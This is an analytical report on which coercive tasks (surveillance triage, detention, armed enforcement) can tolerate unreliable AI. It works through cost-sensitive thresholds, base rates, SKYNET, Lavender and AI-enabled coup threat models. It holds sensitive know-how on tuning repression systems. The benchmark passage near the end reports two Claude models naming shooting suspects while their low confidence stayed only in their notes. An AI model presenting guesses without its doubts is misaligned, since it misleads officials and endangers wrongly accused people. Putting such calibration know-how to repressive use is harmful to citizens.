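# Which Coercive and Administrative Tasks Can Tolerate Unreliable AI

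## What an error is and who pays for it

Error tolerance is how much error someone can accept from a system before it stops being worth using. It varies widely among the jobs that keep a ruler in power, such as surveillance, detention, propaganda, crowd control and supply. Here, a ruler is the person or small group that holds power or is trying to seize it, in any kind of state, and each of these jobs is a function. The consequences of a mistake can range from a few wasted hours of an official's time to the ruler's loss of the state. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do parts of several functions, though imperfectly.

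Leaked slides about an American program show how the harm from a mistake depends on the task. In June 2012 analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) presented SKYNET, which scored mobile phones in Pakistan by how closely their use resembled that of couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the slides. The analysts had seven couriers' phones to learn from and about 55 million phones to search. Among the phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. One slide listed his terrorist watch list number and labelled him a member of al-Qaeda. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and spent his career covering the Taliban and al-Qaeda (The Intercept, 2015), and reporters on that beat travel much as couriers do.

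If the agency uses the score only to choose whose phones to watch, Zaidan loses his privacy and the agency's analysts waste hours on a journalist. The same error kills him if an air force picks its targets from that list, and a government then has to explain a well-known journalist's death to his network's viewers.

The slides don't show that the NSA used the scores for strikes, but similar scores have reportedly been used that way in Gaza. The Israeli military's Lavender system gives residents a score for the suspected likelihood that they belong to an armed group. According to the reports that Human Rights Watch (2024) examined, officers set the score above which they can mark a person as a target. The military describes the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Neither program is a clear case of a government repressing its own citizens, but few domestic systems are documented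 in such detail.

### Why reliability decides how soon rulers can do without people

Rulers have always needed helpers who can refuse. Soldiers can decline to fire, officials can delay an order, and informers can keep quiet. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from Forethought, a research institute for AI strategy, argues that even dictators share power with the soldiers, civil servants and workers they depend on. Throughout history, these people's reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders has held rulers back. AI systems loyal to one person would remove the need for these people. The report's main concern is the army, where robots that fully replace soldiers could obey a single commander. The replacement would not have to be complete, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out of it.

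In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson cites a military regime in Ghana that handed power back because dissatisfaction was so widespread. He says sufficiently powerful AI may make it possible to replace the people whose cooperation such a regime lacks.

The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills that matter for seizing power, which is far beyond what systems could do in April 2025. But a ruler can replace informers as soon as software does their work well enough, while keeping human soldiers. How reliable the AI must be depends on the task. If a surveillance program is still useful when it is wrong nine times in ten, but an armed robot is a liability when it is wrong once in ten thousand times (both figures are illustrative), then informers will lose their power to refuse long before soldiers do.

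Some evidence suggests that some coercive tasks don't need very capable AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six systems from six countries and concluded that authoritarian use does not depend on highly capable models. One of the six is the policing platform in Xinjiang, in western China. It collects data with advanced computer vision, but investigators found that simple rules, not machine-learning predictions, determined whom the police detained. Enforcement seems to require more capable AI. Jie (Jason) Lian, in the *Journal of Democracy* (October 2026), calls it the "last-mile problem" of authoritarian AI because a ruler who can see everything still relies on henchmen to act on it, and henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey.

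### The vocabulary of errors

An error here is an act or a failure to act that the ruler would not have wanted if they had known the facts. A false positive is acting against someone or something that was no threat, as when an agency puts a reporter on a list of couriers. A false negative is failing to act against a real threat. To keep false positives rare, SKYNET's designers let the program miss half of the known couriers in testing.

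At that setting the program wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of ordinary phones. The figure fell to 0.008 percent after the analysts added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier". Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) calculates that 0.18 percent of 55 million people is about 99,000. The lower rate gives 4,400.

Whether 4,400 false alarms is a lot depends on how many real couriers there were. The base rate is the share of real threats among all the people or cases examined. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real threats. Nobody outside the agency, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows the number of couriers, so the table below assumes a number. Each row also assumes 55 million phones and a program that finds half of the couriers.

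| Couriers assumed | False alarm rate | Couriers flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18% | 50 | 99,000 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 0.008% | 50 | 4,400 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.008% | 5,000 | 4,400 | 53% |

The last two rows describe the same program at the same setting. Only the base rate differs, yet precision rises from about one in ninety to better than one in two. A buyer therefore learns very little from a seller's false alarm rate about how many of the people on the list belong there. Real threats to a ruler are usually rare, so the middle row is more typical.

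The remaining term is the decision threshold, the score above which a system flags a case or acts on it. Classifiers of this kind produce a likelihood, as RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out, and somebody has to decide what likelihood is enough. SKYNET's results show the effect of moving the line. Of the 100 phones with the highest scores, 6 were already under NSA surveillance for other reasons; of the top 500, 21 were. A looser threshold caught more phones that the agency cared about and a smaller proportion of them, 4.2 percent instead of 6. (Being under surveillance already is only a rough stand-in for being a courier.)

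All the SKYNET figures deserve suspicion. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who objected that there were too few known terrorists to train and test a model, and that the test was worthless if the agency used the same records for both. The slides partly address the second objection, since the analysts held each courier's phone out of training before trying to find it. But they do not resolve the first, because a miss rate measured on seven phones could be far from the true rate.

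Lavender's reported accuracy is much better than SKYNET's. Sania and colleagues cite a 10 percent error margin in identifying militants. If that means one in ten of the people marked was not a militant, precision was 90 percent. SKYNET could have approached that only if couriers had been very common. But on a list of 10,000 people, 90 percent precision would still mean 1,000 wrongly marked for attack. An evaluator therefore needs to know how much harm the errors do as well as how accurate the system is.

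### Three payers

An error can harm the person wrongly targeted, the ruler and the ruler's own staff, but rarely to the same degree. The mistake about Zaidan had been harming him since at least 2012. After learning of the slides, Zaidan told The Intercept (2015), "To monitor and bug journalists is absolutely immoral and unethical." The agency was embarrassed, but only once the slides leaked.

This report calls a mistake "cheap" when it does little harm to the ruler, even though it may do enormous harm to the victims. Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2007), in *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, cite Soviet security statistics for 1930–1932 and 1937–1938, when extrajudicial tribunals had 715,272 people executed and sent 928,892 to camps for counter-revolutionary offences. Together they made up 1.5 percent of the adult population. Whatever harm the errors in those campaigns did to Stalin,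 he remained in power until his death in 1953.

The errors did harm Stalin's staff. In July 1937 Nikolai Ezhov, head of the Soviet secret police (NKVD), issued an order setting regional limits that totaled 75,950 executions and 193,000 prison sentences. The tribunals eventually passed 767,397 sentences. The Politburo, the party's top committee, which Stalin controlled, had approved 183,750 of the increase, and the NKVD had approved another 300,615 on its own. Gregory and colleagues argue that this gap let Stalin blame the excesses on Ezhov, who maintained under interrogation that he had kept Stalin informed. When Stalin abruptly stopped the campaign, regional offices had also carried out about 30,000 more executions than had been approved, which left them open to punishment.

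So staff can take blame that would otherwise fall on the ruler. Automation may remove some of that protection. A ruler who has replaced the secret police with software has no police chief like Ezhov to accuse, though a developer or supplier might take the blame instead. Staff who expect to be blamed for a system's mistakes also have a reason to resist the system or hide what it does.

### Error and cruelty

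Quotas make it harder to say what counts as an error. Ezhov told his officers to "beat, threaten without sorting out", and when they asked about prisoners in their seventies and eighties he answered, "If they can stand, shoot them." An officer who follows such orders to fill a quota has not misidentified anyone. Neither has a regime that terrorises at random so that everybody is afraid. It deliberately harms people who did nothing, so a more accurate classifier would not help it.

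A workable test is whether the ruler would have spared this person if better information had been freely available. If so, the act was an error, even if the ruler knew to expect many like it. If not, it was cruelty or policy, and no measure of system accuracy applies to it. Many cases contain both. *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, in +972 Magazine, cites sources who say that Israeli officials significantly lowered the criteria for which targets the military could kill in their homes. Experts told the magazine that the carnage in Gaza resulted from concerted human decisions. A death that follows from looser criteria is not a classifier's false positive. Analysts also reportedly made a habit of checking a name on Lavender's list for 20 seconds, just long enough to confirm that the target was male. This is harder to classify, because the analysts may have wanted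 the right people, but somebody had decided that finding them was not worth more than 20 seconds. The Israeli military says that its analysts verify that targets meet the criteria of international law and its own directives.

To tell these things apart, an evaluator has to consider the orders, quotas and thresholds as well as the number of people wrongly hit.

### Whether errors against subjects are cheap

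*Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2011) makes the clearest case that a ruler can tolerate errors against subjects. It argues that when information about enemies is poor, a rational dictator will knowingly kill and imprison people who are not enemies. In the 2007 version's model, a revolt succeeds once the share of enemies in the population passes some limit, and the dictator eliminates people until the share is back below it. The secret police label each person correctly with a certain probability, and the dictator acts on the labels.

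Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of the population are enemies, the limit is 8 percent, and the police classify each person correctly 80 percent of the time. Then only 31 of every 100 people labeled enemies are enemies. To get under the limit, the dictator has to eliminate nearly 9 percent of the population, compared with about 2 percent if the police had perfect information. Those eliminated include innocent people amounting to about 6 percent of the population. In the model, this is still worthwhile for the dictator if the cost per person is low enough.

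The model treats each innocent person eliminated as a fixed loss to the dictator and ignores the possibility that their relatives will become enemies. Including that effect can make the eliminations no longer worthwhile for the dictator. In the example, every 100 eliminations remove 31 enemies and 69 innocents, so if every two innocents eliminated turned just one other person against the dictator, the dictator would have more enemies after the campaign than before it.

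Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that wrongful repression builds a backlash, while a threshold strict enough to avoid it lets real threats through, so the ruler can only choose which of these risks to accept. They are arguing against the common assumption that AI favours autocracies because no oversight or public accountability slows them down. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) also question this assumption in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*.

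The two camps are closer than they look. Anastasopoulos grants, in the ECPS interview *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, that AI strengthens authoritarian control in the short run, so part of the disagreement is about how long it takes for errors to hurt the ruler. The rest is about whether people learn of the error, hold the ruler responsible, and can do anything about it. All three depend heavily on the task. People who are wrongly watched may never find out, but the family of someone wrongly detained usually knows within a day.

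## Working out how much error a task can bear

A function such as policing is too broad to price as a whole. Police decide whose phone to monitor, whom to question, whom to detain and when to let someone go, and a mistake costs something different each time. So an evaluator first splits the function into single decisions, each a choice between acting and not acting in one case. (Where one decision feeds the next, their errors also multiply.)

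Each decision has four possible outcomes: the ruler acts against a real threat, acts against someone harmless, leaves a real threat alone, or leaves a harmless person alone. The evaluator then works out whom each error harms and how much of the harm falls on the ruler, because only the ruler's share determines whether the ruler gains from using the system. Harm to victims and staff counts if it also ends up hurting the ruler, for instance when a shopkeeper whom the police wrongly questioned joins the opposition, or when officers start to shirk.

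The next step is to estimate roughly how bad each outcome would be, in money or otherwise. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, includes wasted time and the severity of an illness, and warns against measuring outcomes from different starting points. Elkan's example is a published dataset of German loan applicants, whose table of costs charged a bank 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for turning away a good customer, and nothing for either correct decision. But a bank that turns someone away has the same money afterwards whoever the applicant was, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. The equivalent mistake here would be to count a prevented uprising as a gain from catching its leader, and then count the same uprising again as a loss from missing the leader.

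Comparing each outcome with doing nothing about the person in question avoids this. Doing nothing then scores zero, and two values remain. B is what the ruler gains by acting against a real threat, including any deterrent effect on others. C is what the ruler loses by acting against someone harmless. A ruler who misses a real threat forgoes B.

### The break-even rule

If a flagged person is a real threat with probability p, acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. On average it pays when

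p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C).

The right-hand side is the break-even precision, at which acting on the system's flags leaves the ruler no better or worse off. Elkan derives the general version of this rule from a table of four costs. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same rule from the benefit of treating a sick patient and the harm of treating a healthy one. The break-even precision depends only on the ratio of C to B, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

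Doctors have a practical way of estimating that ratio. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, applied the rule in reverse. They reasoned that the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment reveals how the patient weighs needless treatment against a missed disease. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, suggest asking a doctor how many men they would biopsy to find one dangerous prostate cancer. A doctor who answers "ten at most" accepts nine unnecessary biopsies per cancer, which puts the threshold at 10 percent. The corresponding question for a ruler is how many harmless people they would detain to catch one real conspirator. An evaluator can look for clues to the answer in orders and quotas.

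Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that a system gets right, is a poor measure because it treats both kinds of error as equally serious. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was still the most common measure at two of them. They point out that judging criminal sentencing by accuracy equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release.

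The break-even rule applies to each part of a list as well as to the whole. Suppose that the 21 phones already under surveillance were the only real threats in SKYNET's top 500, and that the break-even precision was 4 percent. Acting on the whole list would bring a net gain, because 4.2 percent of the phones on it would be real threats. But 6 of the 21 were among the top 100, which leaves 15 among the other 400, or 3.75 percent, so acting on those 400 would bring a net loss. An evaluator who looks only at the average precision will overestimate how much of the list is worth acting on for the ruler.

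### The same system at different prices

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that 1,000 of the 1,000,000 people in a region are real threats to the ruler. A system flags 80 percent of the threats and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. That gives 800 true flags and 19,980 false ones, a precision of 3.85 percent. Its accuracy is 98 percent, which is lower than the 99.9 percent a system would score by never flagging anybody.

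Suppose the ruler uses the flags to decide whom to watch, with B at 100 and C at 1. The break-even precision is 1/101, or about 1 percent, which the system easily exceeds. The true flags produce a gain of 80,000 and the false ones a loss of 19,980. Now suppose armed machines shoot the people flagged and the ruler loses 5,000 from each wrongful killing, with B still at 100 for simplicity. The break-even precision rises to 98 percent. The gain from the 800 true flags would offset the loss from only 16 false ones, so the false positive rate would have to fall about 1,250-fold.

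| C, with B = 100 | Break-even precision | False flags the ruler can afford | Highest false positive rate that still pays | Ruler's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 80,000 | 8% | +60,020 |
| 4 | 3.8% | 20,000 | 2% | +80 |
| 50 | 33% | 1,600 | 0.16% | −919,000 |
| 5,000 | 98% | 16 | 0.0016% | −99,820,000 |

The conclusion reverses when C is about 4, because the system produces 25 false flags for every true one. So an evaluator can ask whether catching one threat is worth 25 false flags to this ruler, without valuing each separately.

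The system can also be the wrong choice when mistakes cost the ruler very little. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares every test with two simpler policies, treating everybody and treating nobody. If C, the cost of wrongly acting against one person, were below about 0.02, acting against everybody would beat the system, because it would also catch the 200 threats that the system misses. Human watchers' wages would normally keep C above that, but it might fall lower if machines can read everyone's messages for almost nothing.

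The ruler usually has people doing the job already, so the last step is to compare the system with them. Suppose informers catch 30 percent of the threats and wrongly report 0.5 percent of everyone else, which makes 300 correct reports and 4,995 wrong ones. When C is 1, the ruler gains about 25,000 from the informers and about 60,000 from the system. When C is 3.5, the system still passes the break-even test, but the ruler gains only about 10,100 from it, compared with about 12,500 from the informers. The ruler might switch anyway, because informers have to be paid and can stop reporting when they are most needed. Being rid of them may be worth more to the ruler than the 2,400 lost by switching.

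### What moves the price

A few of the 19,980 people wrongly flagged may belong to the ruler's coalition, the officers, officials and financiers who keep the ruler in power. Suppose that wrongly acting against one of them does the ruler 5,000 units of harm, while the figure for anyone else stays at 1. The ruler still comes out slightly ahead with 12 insiders among the false flags, but 13 produce a net loss. Since 13 people are less than a tenth of a percent of those wrongly flagged, a test on the general population could easily miss the errors that matter most to the ruler.

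Elkan shows how far a threshold can move when the gains and losses from a decision differ from case to case. In his credit card example, refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if the payment is fraudulent and loses it $20 if the payment is legitimate. Approving it loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2 percent if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $20 payment only when the chance of fraud is above 34 percent, but a $2,000 payment when it is above about 3 percent. For a ruler, arresting a loyal general does far more damage than arresting a harmless student, but catching a general who is plotting is also far more valuable than catching a student who is, and which difference is larger depends on the ruler.

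The harm from an error also depends on whether anyone notices it. The NSA's mistake about Zaidan seems to have done the agency little harm until the slides leaked. If an unnoticed error counts as 1 unit of harm and a noticed one as 500, the system in the example does more harm than good once about 120 of the 19,980 people find out. A leak can reveal far more than 120 errors in a day, so it is risky to treat errors as minor just because few people have noticed them.

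Errors do less damage when the ruler can undo them. If staff find and fully repair nine mistakes in ten, the average loss per mistake falls from 40 to 4, and the example system roughly breaks even. Analysts can take a name off a watch list, but nobody can undo a wrongful shooting. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that nothing can substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible. Detention can be only partly undone, because releasing a prisoner ends the detention but may leave the ruler with an enemy. Speed also matters, because somebody has to notice the mistake before the system has acted on it.

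### When every copy fails at once

In a correlated failure, many copies of one system make the same mistake at the same time. This can make the average error rate almost irrelevant.

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a ruler replaces palace guards with 1,000 identical machines, each of which fails on 1 percent of days. Each failed guard is a loss of 1 unit to the ruler. If all 1,000 fail together, opponents enter the palace and the ruler loses 1,000,000 units. If the machines fail independently, about ten are out on a typical day, a total failure practically never happens, and the expected loss is 10 units a day.

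If one in every hundred of each machine's failures comes from a fault that stops all of them, the machines all fail together on one day in 10,000. Each machine still fails on 1 percent of days, but the expected loss rises to about 110 a day, and the ruler has a 31 percent chance of losing everything over ten years. Human guards who each failed independently on 10 percent of days would bring an expected loss of 100 a day, so the machines are slightly worse than the guards even though each is ten times as reliable.

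Robotaxis have already failed in this way. On the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, stalled on roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", Reuters (2026) reported. Nobody was hurt, but Apollo Go stopped taking orders across the city, and the cars returned only in August, mostly in the suburbs, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). China also suspended its authorization of robotaxis for several months, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). A hundred human drivers would not all have stalled on the same evening, even if Apollo Go is safer overall. Baidu's chief, Robin Li, may well be right that its safety record is about ten times that of human drivers, as he said in November, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC* (2026).

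San Francisco had a different kind of joint failure in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but they sent human staff so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up and some cars waited in the road. Waymo then paused the service. Stanford CIS noted that some stalled cars were blocking others. The human backup had coped with smaller outages. Officers who supervise a ruler's machines would likewise cope with small failures but fall behind in a large one if there were only enough of them for ordinary days.

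Using systems from several developers helps less than one might expect. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give the formula for what remains. If N systems have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding systems shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second. In a test of seven language models on 64 trading scenarios, a single model's variance was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so adding an unlimited number of such models would remove only about half of the variance. This variance is the part of a model's trading that the gap between price and true value did not explain, and some of it may have been reasonable. The more capable models were also more correlated with each other.

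Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which language models brought prices closer to the true value as long as the information was good. When every model read the same eight comments claiming that the asset was overvalued, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. Trading is very different from guarding a palace, and Ross and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds outside markets.

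Other tests also found that models tend to fail together. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models all failed on the same 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3 percent. A standard calculation from the average correlation between pairs predicted 0.11 percent. Calculations based on pairwise correlation can therefore understate by about thirtyfold the chance that every model fails, which is the outcome that ruins the ruler in the example.

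*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) objects that models may fail together because some questions are hard. When the paper adjusts for difficulty, much of the measured correlation shrinks and some turns slightly negative. The reason hardly matters to a ruler, because guards who all fail in the same situation leave the palace open whatever the cause. It matters more when comparing AI with human staff, who might find the same situations hard.

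People's errors seem less alike than AI models' errors, at least in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 questions, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Soldiers don't act independently either, and mutinies spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence of correlated failures among deployed AI agents as limited, so the share of failures that occur together may be the hardest number to estimate.

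### Working with guessed prices

An evaluator doesn't need to know exactly how much a wrongful arrest harms a dictator, which nobody can look up. A plausible range is enough, along with the point in it where the better option changes. Vickers and colleagues give an example from prostate cancer. Of 100 men, 25 have a dangerous cancer, and a new test flags 22 of them along with 50 of the others. For a doctor willing to do ten biopsies to find one cancer (a threshold of 10 percent), testing first is slightly worse than doing a biopsy on everybody. For a doctor who would do only five, the test is clearly better. The better option changes at a threshold of about 11 percent, which is within the range of 5 to 20 percent described as reasonable in the article, so the test suits some doctors and not others.

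In the million-person example the flip comes at 25 mistakes per caught threat. Suppose an evaluator thinks the ruler would put up with 50 to 500 mistakes for each catch when the decision is whom to watch. The system passes across the whole range, and the exact price is irrelevant. If the range for shooting people is from one mistake per 50 catches to one mistake per catch, the system fails throughout, even if the guess is wrong by a factor of 20. For detention, a range of 5 to 100 would straddle the flip, and the evaluator would learn more by studying the ruler's position than by testing the software again. (The software's error rate has a range as well, and if errors are rare, narrowing it takes a great many test runs.)

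A ruler's past choices can narrow the range. If Lavender's precision was 90 percent, and officers thought the strikes worthwhile at that rate, then they considered a wrongful strike at most nine times as bad as a correct one was good. This is only an upper limit, and it assumes that somebody weighed the two. Vickers and colleagues admit that an anxious doctor may order a biopsy even when the predicted risk is low, and anxious rulers surely also act on low predicted risks.

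A crisis changes every part of the calculation, including the stakes. If the number of real threats in the example rises from 1,000 to 10,000 and the system's error rates stay the same, precision climbs from 3.85 to 29 percent. But ordinary people also behave unusually in a crisis, and if the system then wrongly flags 10 percent of them instead of 2, precision is only 7.5 percent. Catching a real plotter also matters more, and so does avoiding a shooting that would set off protests across a city. An evaluator therefore has to assess the system separately for a crisis, because one that is reliable enough in quiet times may not be reliable enough then.

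The loss per error also changes as errors accumulate. Suppose the first 10,000 wrongful arrests each cause a loss of 1, and later ones a loss of 10, because by then most families know somebody who has been arrested. The 19,980 false flags then cause a total loss of 109,800, which exceeds the gain of 80,000 from the true flags. The system would have passed if the loss had stayed at 1 per error. Whenever errors feed resistance in this way, the evaluator has to add up the losses from all the errors, because the break-even formula assumes a constant loss per error.

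Finally, the ruler may misjudge the loss from each error. An evaluator needs to estimate both the loss the ruler expects, which determines whether the ruler adopts a system, and the true loss, which determines what happens afterwards. A ruler who believes that each wrongful arrest causes a loss of 1 will expect a total gain of 60,020 from the example system. If the real loss is 10, the system will produce a total loss of 119,800, and the people it flags will be under arrest before the ruler finds out.

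## Choosing whom to put under surveillance

A state can keep records on everyone but can watch only a few people closely. Following one suspect day and night takes a team of officers, and somebody has to read the messages and listen to the calls. Rulers therefore rely on triage, ranking cases so that people or other systems review the most suspicious first. Triage produces many false positives, and how much they harm the ruler depends on what happens to the people flagged.

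### From records to a watch list

The process starts with data such as phone records, bank transfers and camera footage. An error in the data, such as a phone registered in a cousin's name, does the ruler no harm until something uses it. Software then turns each person's records into a score. A high score for a harmless person still does the ruler almost no harm, because the score took little computing power to produce and nobody has acted on it.

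Mistakes begin to do harm in the ranked list. If investigators have time for 500 names, a harmless person in the top 500 takes a place that a plotter at number 501 could have had. The investigators then take a second look, reading each person's file to decide whether to go further, and they spend some of their working time on every harmless person. Full surveillance takes far more time, and the person may notice it.

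*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* gives the example of a system that is 99 percent accurate in a population where one citizen in 10,000 is a real threat. A region of a million people would then have 100 threats. If the 99 percent applies equally to threats and to harmless people, the system flags 99 of the threats and 9,999 harmless people, so only about 1 percent of the people flagged are real threats.

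Suppose, for illustration, that a second look at a person's file takes an hour and full surveillance takes 500 hours per person. Reviewing all million files would take 500 investigators a year, while reviewing the 10,098 flagged files would take five. If those five clear 95 percent of the harmless people they review but wrongly clear 10 percent of the threats, about 500 harmless people and 89 threats remain, a precision of 15 percent. Watching them all would take about 150 investigators a year, compared with about 2,500 for everyone originally flagged. The second look therefore misses ten plotters but saves the work of more than 2,000 investigators.

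Investigators' time is the scarce resource here, and software does not remove the need for it. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, but that a larger share of the new officers worked at desks, plausibly because the technology replaced patrols but somebody still had to analyse its output.

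For most rulers, missing a plotter is much worse than wasting an hour of an investigator's time. Checking the flagged files in the example is worthwhile if finding one plotter is worth more than about 100 of those hours. Any ruler would spend that long to find an officer planning a coup, but might not to find someone who tells jokes about the government, so the ruler's definition of a threat matters as much as the software. Missing someone also matters less if informers are likely to catch the same person.

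Researchers who search for rare things for harmless reasons also prefer false alarms to missed cases. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) tests AI as a first filter for posts about opioids, which people then review. It concludes that in that setting high recall (the share of real cases that a system flags) is preferable to high precision (the share of flagged cases that are real).

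### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that no ruler can set a decision threshold safely, a problem they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. The table shows the dilemma for the same million people, with illustrative figures for the two stricter settings.

| Threshold | Threats flagged | Threats missed | Harmless people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 1% |
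| Medium | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 7% |
| High | 40 | 60 | 50 | 44% |

"There's no perfect setting," Anastasopoulos says in the University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"*. At the low setting, false alarms overwhelm the police. Innocent people who suffer as a result become angry, and others learn that obedience does not keep them safe. At the high setting, the police have a short list on which nearly half the people are plotters, but the system misses 60 others, who are free to organise while the ruler believes all is quiet.

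In their account, automation makes the choice harder. A system that acts on its own turns a small error rate into thousands of wrongful acts. If officers have to approve each alert, the alerts pile up and the ruler loses the speed that made the system attractive. Models also learn from past behavior, but people under surveillance invent slang, change routes and move to private chats.

Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the dilemma to persist even as AI improves, because real threats will still be rare. People will also keep adapting to whatever signals the police rely on, so models will always be trained on behavior that has already changed. And the data will still come from officials who can gain by distorting it. Officials whom the ruler judges on stability have a reason to suppress alerts, while those who have to show vigilance have a reason to inflate them. Vendors may also overstate how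 reliable their products are.

They predict that rulers will respond with "threshold whiplash", tightening control at sensitive moments and then loosening it abruptly when people protest. Their main example is China's pandemic policy, which the government largely abandoned in December 2022 after protests in many cities. The example fits surveillance poorly because lockdowns confined people whether or not any system had flagged them as dangerous. It shows that sweeping restrictions can backfire, but not whether a long watch list can.

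### Flags that rank and flags that punish

The system raises the share of real plotters among the names police have to check from 0.01 percent to 1 percent. It narrows the search about a hundredfold and misses one plotter in a hundred, which is a large gain for a police force that could never have read a million files.

Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute three harms to false positives. Two of them, grievance and the lesson that obedience is no protection, arise only if something happens to the person flagged. The third, a flood of alerts, comes from the flags themselves. Ranking the flags reduces this third harm, because investigators can start at the top of the list and stop when they run out of time, however long it is. The ruler can also set a low threshold for reading files and a much higher one for arrests.

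The result is very different if every flag brings a penalty. Suppose the police punish all 10,098 people, and one in every hundred of the harmless ones joins the opposition. That makes 100 new opponents, more than enough to replace the 99 plotters. *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization* (Steinert and Dworschak, 2022), a study of East Germany, describes political imprisonment as self-defeating because it raises the risk of protest through its effects on both the prisoners and everybody else. China's Health Code tied a penalty directly to the flag, since a red code could keep a person at home.

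A ruler who intends only to rank people may still end up punishing them. An official who receives a list of 10,098 names may have no time to check them, and may expect blame if one of them later turns out to be a plotter. Penalising everyone on the list protects the official but harms the ruler's interests. An evaluator therefore has to find out what officials do with a flag in practice.

The article acknowledges that AI can strengthen authoritarian rule by triaging leads for human review, filtering content with predictable cues, and identifying known individuals in controlled settings. It considers AI far less reliable at picking out risky people from millions of ordinary citizens. The base rate accounts for much of the difference. Suppose investigators have already narrowed a case down to 200 people, 50 of whom are involved. The 99 percent accurate system would then have a precision of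 97 percent, compared with 1 percent in the whole region.

The article's claim that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events" goes too far. If accuracy rose from 99 to 99.9 percent, precision in the example would rise from 1 to 9 percent, and at 99.99 percent accuracy half of the flags would be correct. But more computing power cannot separate two people whose records look the same, as may be true of a plotter who leaves the phone at home and a grandmother who has never owned one. Nobody knows how much of the remaining error is of this kind. The claim about adaptation is therefore stronger than the one about arithmetic. It also means that the plotters a system misses are probably not a random sample, since the most careful ones are likely to be the hardest to find.

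### Can language models take the second look?

If investigators' time is the main constraint, much depends on whether AI can read the files too. A machine that did this reliably would let a ruler keep a low threshold for flagging people without creating more alerts than investigators could handle. Tests published in 2026 suggest that language models are already good at some of this work but bad at the part that matters most for choosing whom to watch.

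*Kierston & KierstonBench* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) simulated about 125,000 residents of Allentown, Pennsylvania, along with the records that phone companies, banks, licence-plate cameras and government offices would hold on them. Sixteen models then had 20 minutes for each of 32 tasks. All sixteen got full marks for working out who was behind an account and for matching a licence plate. Both tasks start from a known identifier and resemble the identification of known suspects that Anastasopoulos and Lian concede.

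In five other tasks, a crime such as a shooting or an abduction had just taken place, and the model had to name a suspect from the city's records. No model found a perpetrator in any of the 80 attempts. The models named the wrong people in 53 and nobody in the other 27. Some models treated a criminal record or a gun licence as evidence of involvement. Two Claude models named suspects in the shootings even when they had recorded low confidence in their notes, so an official who saw only the names would not have known about the doubts.

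Four of OpenAI's GPT-6 models declined to name anyone in any of the five cases, which would have spared investigators some false leads but would not have identified a culprit. The scoring gave zero for declining and penalised wrong names, but a ruler who only wants leads might prefer a wrong name to no name.

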